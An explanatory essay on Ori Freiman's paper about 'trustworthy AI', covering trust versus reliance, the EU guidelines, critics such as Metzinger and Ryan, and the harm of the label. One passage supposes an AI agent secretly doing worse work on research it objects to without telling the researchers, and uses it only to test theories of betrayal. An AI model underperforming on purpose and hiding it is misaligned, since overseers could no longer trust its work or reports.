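# Ori Freiman's paper on the concept of "trustworthy AI"

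## What is "trustworthy AI", and what dispute did the paper enter?

*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) is a short paper by the philosopher Ori Freiman about the phrase "trustworthy AI", which governments, companies and researchers use for the kind of artificial intelligence they want. Many philosophers who study trust object to the phrase because, they argue, a machine is not the sort of thing anyone can trust. Freiman explains where that objection comes from, reviews four published versions of it and asks what could go wrong if people keep calling AI trustworthy. He expects the phrase to stay, so he also considers what the objectors should do. Most of the paper reports other people's arguments, and the words "conceptual nonsense" in its title come from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

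The programme for *Trust and the Ethics of AI*, an online conference of the University of Toronto Centre for Ethics on 20 June 2022, lists a talk by Freiman with the paper's title plus the question "What's Next?". The journal AI and Ethics published the paper online later that year and included it in volume 3, issue 4 (pages 1351 to 1360), dated November 2023, so "Freiman 2022" and "Freiman 2023" refer to the same work. He had written his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on trust in technologies, with blockchain networks and conversational AI as his main cases. According to McMaster University's profile page *Ori Freiman*, he then held a postdoctoral post at the Ethics of AI Lab in Toronto, where he worked on trustworthy AI and its relation to policy-making, before moving to McMaster's Digital Society Lab.

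### Trust and reliance

The objection rests on a distinction that people blur in everyday speech. Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend for the weekend. She has been relying on the car, planning her mornings on the expectation that it will start. When it doesn't, she is disappointed, but the car has not wronged her. Its reliability is how regularly it starts, which a mechanic could measure.

Her attitude to the friend is different. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) use much the same example in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*. They argue that someone who trusts you with a car thinks you are likely enough to treat it well, and also presumes that you want to look after it, not only out of self-interest. That presumption makes the attitude trust, and it explains why a friend who hides a dent can betray the lender but a flat battery cannot. People can also rely on someone without trusting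 them. If the woman hands over the keys only because she holds a deposit large enough to cover any damage, she isn't counting on the friend's goodwill.

Trustworthiness means deserving trust, which is different from being trusted. A woman may refuse to trust a friend who deserves it, and people may trust a charming swindler.

Freiman makes the same distinction. He describes reliability as a law-like regularity that people can predict and calculate, and trust as a moral relationship in which one side expects goodwill from the other or counts on them to honour a commitment. People also call objects such as ladders and brakes trustworthy. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public attitudes to an AI decision-support tool for use during childbirth, gives a plausible explanation: the speaker is referring indirectly to the people and processes behind the object.

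### The European guidelines

The phrase "trustworthy AI" spread in large part through the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. The group finished the guidelines in nine months, as its coordinator Nathalie Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

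On 18 December 2018, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public consultation. The group's 52 members called trustworthy AI their "north star" and defined it by two components. The first, "ethical purpose", meant that people must develop, deploy and use AI in ways that respect fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core values. The second was technical robustness and reliability, since poor engineering can do harm even where intentions are good. The draft then set out ten requirements, including accountability, human oversight, non-discrimination, privacy and safety. It had no legal force and did not state the Commission's official position, but the group planned a way for organisations to endorse it voluntarily.

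The members were open about their commercial aims. They expected trust to speed the uptake of AI, wanted ethics to inspire "a unique brand of AI", and offered the draft as a starting point for discussing "Trustworthy AI made in Europe".

More than 500 comments came in, and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It now had three components. A trustworthy system, in the summary on the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), is lawful, ethical and robust, and the robustness has a social side as well as a technical one. The ten requirements had become seven:

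- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety, which covers resistance to attack, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan for failures
- privacy and data governance, including the quality of the data and legitimate access to it
- transparency, which includes traceability, explanations suited to the person who needs them, and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system
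- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, with access for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being, with future generations taken into account
- accountability, through audits and accessible redress

Organisations tested an accompanying checklist between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the group published a revised version that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

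The seven requirements are a mixture when viewed in terms of the distinction between trust and reliance. Accuracy and resistance to attack are matters of reliability, while oversight, audits and redress are work that people and organisations have to do. None requires a machine to have goodwill. The group also wanted trustworthiness to extend to all the actors and processes in a system's life cycle. It had already counted trust in laws, norms, and the business and governance models around AI as parts of trust in AI in the draft, where it described trust in the technology itself as running "through the way it is built and used".

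It is therefore hard to say that the HLEG simply claimed a machine can deserve trust as a friend does. But the group left unclear how the different objects of trust relate to one another. Rathkopf and Heinrichs complain that the guidelines equate trust in a technology with trust in the social system that manages it, which they find nearly as doubtful as equating trust in a prison system with trust in a prisoner. Researchers at Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) reviewed a body of AI guidelines and found that most also lump together trust between persons, trust in institutions and trust in technology.

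It is unknown who coined the phrase "trustworthy AI", and Freiman could not trace its source. He links its first wave of popularity to the December 2018 draft, citing worldwide Google search figures, though these can only show when interest rose, not where the phrase came from. The timing elsewhere fits his account. A US executive order of February 2019 called for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on trustworthy AI that May. But labels such as "ethical AI", "responsible AI" and "beneficial AI" were already in circulation, and officials outside Europe could have started using "trustworthy" independently. The European Commission credits the group's documents with having "shaped the concept of Trustworthy AI", which does not amount to saying that the group invented it.

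### Criticism from inside the group

The harshest attack on the guidelines came from Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz who had helped write them as the European University Association's representative on the HLEG. In the week of publication he wrote an opinion piece for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, long extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and wrote: "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)." He argued that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. In a passage that Freiman quotes, he called the idea "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". He concluded that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing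 future markets, and that ethics debates served as decoration for an investment strategy.

The conclusion does not follow from the point about machines, because people can use a confused concept in good faith. The draft's remarks on branding and uptake support it better. The example of the untrustworthy government is also a weaker objection to the guidelines than it may seem. The HLEG's definition includes lawful and ethical use, so a robust system used by an abusive police force would not meet it. The worry still applies if a product is labelled when it is sold, before anyone knows who will use it.

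Metzinger had mixed views of the guidelines. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of, but in the same piece he called them the best text in the world on the subject and said the United States and China had nothing comparable. Freiman records in a footnote that Metzinger thought the initiative was the best available platform for further discussion. In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (exactly right) and set out with evident sympathy the case for ethically trustworthy technology as Europe's selling point in global competition, a case close to the marketing story he had mocked in 2019.

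Metzinger accuses industry of ethics washing, the use of ethical language to deflect criticism or regulation without any change in conduct. At a conference in Paris, he told university leaders that firms "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. Firms keep developing their products during these debates, while legislators who wait for the outcome act late or not at all. Freiman adds tactics from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A company may promote self-regulation while lobbying against new law, choose principles after the fact to justify what it already does, respond to an ethical problem with public relations, or move unethical work to countries with weaker rules.

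How far this describes the HLEG is difficult to judge from outside. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with him about "ethical white-washing". But the two had worked together on text for the guidelines that the group did not adopt, so Häggström is hardly an independent witness. The campaign group Article 19, which Freiman also cites, similarly complained from outside that industry had too much influence at the expense of civil society. Such testimony is good evidence that some participants felt outweighed, but weaker evidence of what the industry members intended.

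A year later, in April 2020, Metzinger returned to the subject in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a Tagesspiegel Background article written with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and another member of the group. The article is remembered for its last sentence, that the few ethicists among the 52 members "have been nothing but a fig leaf". They were criticizing the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, which the Commission had written without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. Members learned of the White Paper from the press.

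The two authors, who are among the best-known critics in the debate, were milder about the phrase itself. They wrote that everybody involved knew of "fundamental conceptual problems" with calling a technology trustworthy, as opposed to the people who use it. But they found the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", and they used the phrase as a standard of judgement themselves when they wrote that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI".

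### The initiative and the concept

Freiman quotes both articles in his introduction and then sets most of their content aside. He observes that Metzinger's remarks contain two separable criticisms, one of the HLEG and the story it told about trustworthy AI, and one of the use of the concept. Freiman's paper deals only with the second. He presents the fig-leaf remark as a criticism of the HLEG's own process, although Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were writing about the White Paper. This matters little, since he does not build on the remark.

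It makes sense to separate the question of whether companies captured the guidelines from the question of whether "trustworthy" can apply to a machine. The first concerns money, membership and motives, and minutes and interviews could help settle it. The second concerns the meaning of a word, and evidence of lobbying would not answer it, because an idea's coherence doesn't depend on the motives of the people who promote it.

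However, because Freiman treats the concept apart from the documents that made it popular, he largely neglects their wording. He discusses neither the three components nor the seven requirements. He comes closest when he reports that Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), finds three possible objects of trust in the guidelines: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole system of both. An objection to trusting machines applies only to the first, so whether it applies to officials' use of "trustworthy AI" depends on which of the three they mean.

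In a single sentence, Freiman also names the United States, China and the European Union as advancing legislation that builds on the concept. He cites a web page of the US National AI Initiative, a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Only the last is a legislative text. These sources are fair evidence that the phrase had reached all three powers by 2021. They do not establish that officials in each meant the same thing by it, and Freiman does not compare the sources' wording.

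## Why do some philosophers say that a machine cannot be trusted?

The argument against trusting machines has six steps:

1. Trusting someone means depending on them while expecting goodwill or commitment from them.
2. Something that can have neither goodwill nor commitments is not a proper object of trust.
3. Machines can have neither.
4. Anyone who trusts a machine has therefore misplaced their trust.
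5. Only a proper object of trust can deserve trust or fail to deserve it.
6. A machine is therefore neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

Freiman gives the argument in prose, and the critics he reviews emphasize different steps. Step 5 comes from Mark Ryan, who writes in *In AI We Trust* that nothing can be worthy of trust unless it has the capacity to be trusted. This step changes the argument from a warning about machines to an objection to the language used about them. If step 6 is right, calling AI "trustworthy" is a category error, like calling a lift honest, and so is calling it "untrustworthy".

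The argument allows that people do trust machines. A man who confides in a chatbot may sincerely expect kindness from it, and the argument implies only that he is mistaken. The critics can therefore answer the objection, which Al records in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, that they deny an attitude some people really have. Ryan responds similarly to Coeckelbergh, who had suggested that people can have "quasi trust" in robots because robots appear to them as social others. Ryan replies that quasi trust is simply misplaced trust.

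### Betrayal, discretion and machinery

Steps 1 and 2 depend on the distinction between trust and reliance, for which Freiman names three sources. The oldest is *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. She imagines shoppers who know that someone has poisoned food in their local shop. They may keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. In another of her examples, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down. Baier is contrasting two ways of depending on a human being, and her distinction does not settle whether a machine could have a will, good or bad.

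Freiman quotes the second idea, that trust gives the other person discretion which they may abuse, from a 1993 article by the political theorist Russell Hardin. Baier makes a similar point with the example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. Even if she acts from goodwill, she has overstepped what the parents entrusted to her. But Hardin's own account of trust does not fit well with a theory based on goodwill. An earlier version of his article, *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), treats trust as a matter of practical rationality for people with limited knowledge. In an extract from his 2002 book, available on the website of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that I trust you because you value our relationship and so have your own reason to look after my interests.

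He still reaches the same verdict on machines. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley quotes him as refusing to trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. If trust required only discretion, the automaton could qualify, since a driving system that picks its own route has some. Presumably it fails to qualify because it has no interests of its own that could include his.

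Only the third source mentions machines. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". Nickel's *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011) quotes more of the passage, in which Jones says that she relies on her computer not to destroy documents and on her old car to get her about, but that people can trust only things that have wills. Freiman introduces her claim with "therefore", as if it followed from the other two ideas, but it follows only if machines have no wills. That assumption was hardly controversial for a car in 1996, but it needs new support as machines change.

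Other accounts of trust replace goodwill with commitment or responsiveness. Jones herself held in 2012 that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. In Freiman's summary, people also expect those they trust to know they are trusted. This is stricter than Baier's account, which allows for trust that the trusted person never notices. Viehoff (2023) observes that the most prominent accounts all start from trust between persons and add some interpersonal attitude to reliance. Such accounts unsurprisingly exclude machines, and a defender of "trustworthy AI" can fairly ask why trust between persons should set the standard for all trust.

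### The people behind the machine

Someone who claims to trust a bridge, a ladder or a set of brakes may really mean that they trust the people responsible for it. Freiman calls explanations of this kind the "anthropocentric view of trust". Those who hold this view do not ascribe human agency to technology, and they look to the humans behind it on questions of trust or responsibility. Their slogan, "technology is humanity at work", comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt.

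In a footnote, Freiman separates two versions of this view. On the strong version, only people and institutions, not technologies, can be the actual objects of trust. On the weak version, a technology is an object of trust, but closer inspection shows that people and institutions are too. Freiman does not spell out how the two versions differ in what they imply for the phrase "trustworthy AI". Under the strong version it can only be shorthand for trustworthy makers and operators, while under the weak version it is incomplete but not nonsense. Freiman says that both versions reduce trust in technology to trust in people, but it is unclear how a technology can remain an object of trust after that reduction.

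Nickel, a philosopher of technology, thinks trust in a machine cannot be reduced to trust in the people who make it. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees don't fire the ignition, so he cannot be trusting them to do it. If he trusts anything to start the car, he must be trusting the car itself.

Someone who trusts a machine, in his sense, thinks it worth relying on and also feels entitled to its performance, because that is what the machine is for. His evidence is the anger people feel at a computer that will not print. He argues that a failed prediction should produce puzzlement, not anger. Nobody has reason to be angry with a coin for landing tails, but people do have reason to be angry when a vending machine fails to recognise the coin. Freiman cites the published version of this chapter (2013) for his definition of reliance without mentioning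 that it defends trust in artefacts.

Nickel's examples suggest that some attitudes short of full trust are more than a calculation of odds. They do less to refute the critics, because Nickel concedes that moral emotions such as blame and betrayal would be out of place in these cases, so a critic can accept that such attitudes exist without calling them trust.

### Ryan's five components

Freiman calls Ryan's *In AI We Trust* perhaps the most encompassing analysis of trust in this debate. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three accounts. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do as hoped. The affective account requires belief in their goodwill, and the normative account requires an expectation about what they ought to do. Ryan then breaks "A trusts B to do X" into five components. The table shows which components each account requires, and its last column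 covers the self-driving car, one of his recurring examples.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: A is confident that B will do X | needed | needed | needed | passes |
| Competence: A believes that B is able to do X | needed | needed | needed | passes |
| Vulnerability: A is exposed to what B does | needed | needed | needed | passes |
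| Betrayal: A may feel betrayed if B does not do X | not needed | needed | needed | fails |
| Motivation: A's view of why B will do X | any motive will do | goodwill towards A | commitment to the relationship with A | fails |

A passenger can be confident that the car will get her to work. Many people lack such confidence. Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful about AI, but he points out that people once had the same doubts about trains and telephones. He treats competence as an engineering problem, except for moral competence. The passenger is clearly vulnerable because her life depends on the car. A pedestrian's life may depend on it too, even though the pedestrian never chose this.

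Ryan discusses betrayal using a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take over the car. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the robot's software left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

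As Ryan lists it, the betrayal component requires only that A *may feel* betrayed, and a passenger may well feel betrayed by a car. To exclude the car, Ryan has to ask whether the feeling would be justified, and he answers that the car is not a moral agent. The car fails on motivation for the same reason, so the two failures in the table amount to a single failure.

The argument therefore depends on motivation. On the affective account, goodwill means that the trusted party has the truster's interests at heart and is moved by the thought that the truster is counting on them. Ryan accepts that engineers can program motivational states and imitate emotional reactions. But he holds that narrow AI feels nothing, so its decisions do not matter to it and it cannot care about the person relying on it.

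On the normative account, B must instead understand the relationship, be free to judge whether honouring the trust is right, and be a suitable target of blame. In Ryan's example, a friend asks you to keep a secret, which turns out to be that he has a politician locked in his basement. You may betray him, and you can give your reasons. To show that AI cannot bear responsibility, Ryan mostly argues that companies should bear it. Andreas Matthias had claimed that nobody has enough control over learning machines to answer for what they do. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to "shrug its metaphorical shoulders" after a crash because the car made its own decisions. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but it does not prove that the machine could never share the blame. For that, Ryan needs the separate and plausible claim that present machines do not understand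 what they owe anyone.

AI satisfies the rational account of trust, but Ryan argues that this account does not describe trust. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Under the rational account, however, they would count as trusting him. Following Onora O'Neill, Ryan adds that people sometimes trust others despite a poor record, as when they make peace with those who have broken their word before.

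The employer example should convince anyone who shares the intuition that his staff do not trust him. Freiman notes that economists usually discuss trust in terms of calculation and risk. Some of them might accept the odd result that the staff do trust him. The dispute with these economists is partly about which attitude to call "trust".

Ryan also considers whether people can trust a network that includes software, as they might trust eBay. He answers that eBay's users trust the company and the people in it, but only rely on the website. He wants the term "reliable AI" to replace "trustworthy AI", so that responsibility stays with those who develop, deploy and use the systems. Freiman doubts that this change will catch on.

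Hatherley makes a similar argument about medicine and also proposes "reliable AI". He argues that a diagnostic system has no motives, and that if it misses a fatal illness, people will blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital. He is more worried than Ryan about what patients could lose. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors and doctors have to defer to it, patients will depend more on something they cannot trust, and their relationships with doctors may become shallower even as their treatment improves.

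### Where the critics disagree

Freiman reviews three other critics alongside Ryan. Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, gives two independent arguments. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises. AI is a set of software techniques, so its only peers are other software techniques, which do not trust. Her definition does not mention goodwill. Her argument also moves quickly from techniques to the systems people build with them, which are what people say they trust.

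Her second argument is that nobody should *need* to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people can be held accountable for it. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than any software. She writes that after every fatal crash of a driverless car, people knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. This would be a reason not to depend on trust even if machines were capable of goodwill. Freiman says that Bryson demonstrates both versions of the anthropocentric view, but her statement that AI "is not a thing to be trusted" fits only the strong version.

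In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Sutrop criticizes the European guidelines for ignoring the difference between trust and reliance. According to Freiman, Sutrop sees trust as two-way communication in which the trusted party shows competence, goodwill and commitment, and the other party wants them to be trustworthy. This requires social cognition, which AI designed for a specific task lacks, so people merely rely on such AI. Sutrop makes an exception for "human-like AI", which people could trust directly.

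In *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* (2021), the philosophers Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong also reject the rational account, according to Freiman, but they count the humans involved as part of the AI system. To be trustworthy, the system must be reliable, monitor its own limitations, take account of the interests of those who trust it (especially the most vulnerable), and disclose how it works and whose financial interests it serves. They think these demands can be met and that trustworthy AI is possible in principle. They object to selling it as a ready-made label and want a "trustworthy AI culture" that involves the public.

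Two of the four positions rule out trust in AI itself, one allows it for machines of a certain kind, and the fourth keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI" by broadening what "AI" refers to. Under all four, people should remain answerable for what AI does. Together, the positions do not support the verdict that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense".

### A prosthesis, a guide dog and a hospital

Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel (2021) reject the traditional view as too narrow. According to Freiman, they point out that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions, none of which is a human being. These examples are relevant to different steps of the argument.

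The prosthesis is the weakest of these examples. A woman with an artificial leg depends on it for her safety at every step, but a critic can say that she relies on the leg and trusts the people who made and fitted it. The example shows how intimate reliance can be, but not that the leg could betray her.

A guide dog is a harder case because it has a will and seems attached to its owner. Ryan remarks that people do not usually feel betrayed when a dog tears up the sofa, but that is a poor comparison for a dog trained to keep someone out of traffic. A guide dog may be trustworthy if trust requires only goodwill, but not if it requires moral responsibility. In the first case, Metzinger would be wrong to say that only humans can be trustworthy. Neither result does much to show that AI can be trusted, because a dog plausibly has the feelings that Ryan says a machine lacks.

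Institutions further complicate the argument that machines cannot be trusted because they lack feelings. A hospital has no feelings of its own, yet it can make commitments, and courts can hold it to them. Freiman accepts groups as objects of trust on a "generous interpretation", and Ryan does not rule out trust in organisations. If a hospital can qualify through its commitments alone, the lack of feelings cannot be what disqualifies a machine. Bryson objects to making AI systems legally responsible too. She argues that legal penalties deter because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and that an AI with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company". A hospital has people inside it whom penalties can reach. The example therefore fits the anthropocentric view better than it first appears to, although it shows that the affective account cannot be the whole theory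 of trust.

Freiman also credits Braun and his colleagues with calling trustworthy AI "a misnomer", even though they ask sceptics not to oppose the project. The two positions are compatible if the name is inaccurate but the project's aims are good.

Sebastian Weydner-Volkmann and Linus Feiten (2021), who use video surveillance as their case, defend the notion of trust in technology on practical grounds. According to Freiman, they think it helps to address society's needs and draws attention to laypeople who could be harmed by attacks on a technology or misuse of it. This is a reason to keep the word "trust", but it doesn't challenge step 3. Ryan could describe the same dangers by asking whether the cameras are reliable and whether their operators are trustworthy.

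### Narrow AI and today's agents

Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because the European guidelines dealt with it and general AI was still speculative in 2020. Freiman similarly writes that technologies, "at least currently", cannot have the attitudes that trust requires. But if a future machine could have goodwill, then machines are not the wrong *kind* of thing to trust, and present ones just lack goodwill. Step 3 would then be a claim about current technology, and calling an AI system trustworthy would be false rather than a category error.

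General-purpose agents now fall outside Ryan's limit, since they handle many kinds of unfamiliar task without human help, and some of what they do could look like a breach of trust. Suppose an agent does worse work on research it seems to object to, and does not tell the researchers. An employee who did this would have betrayed their employer. But training could produce the same behavior, including any expressions of doubt, in a system that cares about nobody, so the behavior alone would not show goodwill or ill will. It would not show moral responsibility either, which on Ryan's account would require the agent to understand what it owed the researchers and to be a fitting target of blame. The case would be a stronger objection to how the older papers describe machines. Ryan describes artificial agents as acting on criteria that designers gave them, and Bryson thought people could know how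 likely a system is to perform its assigned task "and only that task". Neither description would fit an agent that had picked up a habit its developers did not intend and could not detect.

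## What does Freiman himself argue and propose?

In the 2022 paper, Freiman comes close to accepting the argument against trusting machines, but he does not defend it. He writes that the human-centred approach to trust "seems outdated in the era of AIs", and then that keeping it "might be necessary" while technology develops so quickly. He explains neither remark there, but he later gives a reason for the second when he warns that people who trust machines may end up holding machines responsible for what companies do. This reason is practical, so someone could accept it while doubting that the human-centred concept is correct.

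Freiman was blunter in a Toronto Star opinion piece, *AI Products Cannot be Moral Agents*, in which he and Geslevich Packin (2022) called for the technology industry to be accountable for what it develops.

In two papers from 2024, Freiman finds fault with human-centred theories of knowledge. Philosophers usually reserve the word "testimony" for what people tell one another. On the usual view, a chatbot cannot testify because it has no intentions, cannot be assessed as a responsible speaker, and is not a proper object of trust. Yet people form beliefs from its output every day. In the first paper, whose abstract appears on his PhilPeople page, Freiman argues that these beliefs are based on neither testimony nor an instrument, and proposes a new category, technology-based beliefs. The second, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024), defines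 "AI-testimony" as output that states or implies a proposition, is generated by an AI with no other person directly involved, and feels to the recipient much like hearing it from a human. A virtual assistant's answer about vaccination figures qualifies, but a brother's text message read aloud by a phone does not, because the brother wrote it.

But the new term does not change the meaning of the existing ones. Freiman writes that intentions, normative assessment and trust involve human characteristics that do not apply directly to artefacts, and that questions about them "can, and should" lead back to the humans and institutions behind the technology. Here he states the anthropocentric view as his own, more firmly than anywhere in the 2022 paper. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and the social side of knowledge, lists his 2024 work among writings that revise existing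 concepts to suit AI or invent new ones. Freiman invents a new concept so that he can avoid revising existing ones.

His next paper on trust is harder to reconcile with the 2022 one. In *'Opacity' and 'Trust'*, Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025) expect academic discussion to inform future policy, and they mention a standardized trust index for AI systems as one possible result. An index that recorded how much people trust a system would fit the earlier paper, where Freiman never denied that people trust machines. A hospital could treat a high score as a warning if the system had a poor record. But an index that certified how far a system *deserves* trust would be a numerical version of the "trustworthy" label, and Freiman's warning about the label would apply to it.

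Either kind of index would be difficult to build. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI is "not one thing" and varies between systems, individuals and contexts. Freiman and colleagues reject the common belief that a less opaque system always earns more trust. A company might therefore raise its score on an index of public attitudes without making its product easier to scrutinize.

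### How could a word do harm?

Freiman argues that if regulators and the rest of the world keep calling AI trustworthy, they will give AI systems a human-like or institution-like character. People who see a system that way may mistakenly trust it as a moral agent. They then hold the system responsible for what happens, and the people who design, develop, deploy, audit and maintain it escape proper moral and legal scrutiny.

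Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read chest scans, and its maker advertises it as trustworthy. Staff and patients come to think of it as a careful colleague. It misses a tumour in a woman's lung, and she finds out a year later, when the cancer is harder to treat. If Freiman is right, she and the hospital may speak of the AI's mistake as they would of a doctor's. Nobody asks whether the company trained the system on too few scans of patients like her, or why the hospital let it clear scans without a radiologist. She blames the system, which cannot be held responsible, instead of the people who wronged her.

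The woman might instead read "trustworthy" as ordinary praise, just as someone can call a ladder trustworthy and still sue its maker when it collapses. If people do see the system as a colleague, that may be due more to its design than to the brochure. Freiman notes that some chatbots display their answers slowly, as if a person were typing, and add emojis. The woman could also blame both the machine and the company.

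Freiman offers no evidence that the wording has the effect he fears. Experiments published in 2026 bear on parts of his argument, although they did not test the word "trustworthy". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American participants seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered cases such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. The researchers analysed 815 responses and found that human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views. Participants who read articles about the dangers of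 AI did change their views, so the method could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to such wording could still have an effect.

People also seem able to see an AI as the main cause of a harm without excusing its makers. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible in such cases. When the story included a developer, participants gave the human user lower causal ratings, but their judgments of the AI stayed largely the same.

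Freiman's fear about what happens once people do blame a machine has better support. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, including a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Blame first assigned to the AI moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

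Such a shift could cost the woman with the missed tumour all her compensation. Suppose her loss is $100,000, and jurors who first blamed the machine now put 1% of the fault on her for skipping a check-up. She would still recover $99,000 under the American rule of comparative negligence, but nothing under the stricter rule of contributory negligence. The last step in Freiman's argument is therefore plausible, at least for some jurors, but the first step, that the label makes people blame the machine, remains unsupported.

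The HLEG guidelines also make the beginning less likely, because they require accountability. A hospital that followed them would know whom to question about the scan. But a slogan reaches many people who never read the document behind it. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, describes how the misunderstanding could arise if developers use "trust" to mean well-founded confidence in the whole process around a system, while users hear a moral claim about the machine itself.

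A company might also encourage the confusion on purpose. Freiman and Geslevich Packin warn that debates about whether algorithms are sentient or have legal rights let corporations pass responsibility to the AI, in an opinion piece excerpted in the University of Haifa's *AI products cannot be moral agents*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar risk, that companies could blame failures on their AI "agent". Both are warnings, not documented cases. The terms "sentient" and "legal entity" also invite this defence much more directly than "trustworthy" does. A seller who has promised a trustworthy product has arguably given an injured customer a statement to use against the seller in court.

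### Will "reliable AI" replace "trustworthy AI"?

Freiman doubts that Ryan and Hatherley's term "reliable AI" will replace "trustworthy AI". Scholars within a discipline can expect one another to follow shared conventions, but the wider AI ethics community includes policymakers, engineers and investors who have never read the philosophy of trust and have more pressing problems. He argues that correcting them would waste limited resources. Most would ignore the correction, and some of those who took it seriously would still defend "trustworthy AI". By 2022 the phrase was also widespread, and governments were moving from principles to legislation.

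He was right about Europe. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Article 1 lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the law's purposes. The Act places duties on people and organisations, and none on the AI system itself. For example, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and keep technical documentation, and deployers must assign people to oversee the systems. This counts against the harm argument, at least as a claim about law, because legislators used the phrase and still held humans accountable. Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions also divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

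American usage has been less steady. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a risk management framework that lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, making reliability a part of trustworthiness instead of a substitute for it. President Biden put "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in the title of his executive order on AI that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as part of a change in policy, not in response to philosophers' objections to the wording. In China, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer technology. This wording is closer to Ryan's, but it is weak evidence of a shift because Chinese officials could use both sets of words and translators have some latitude.

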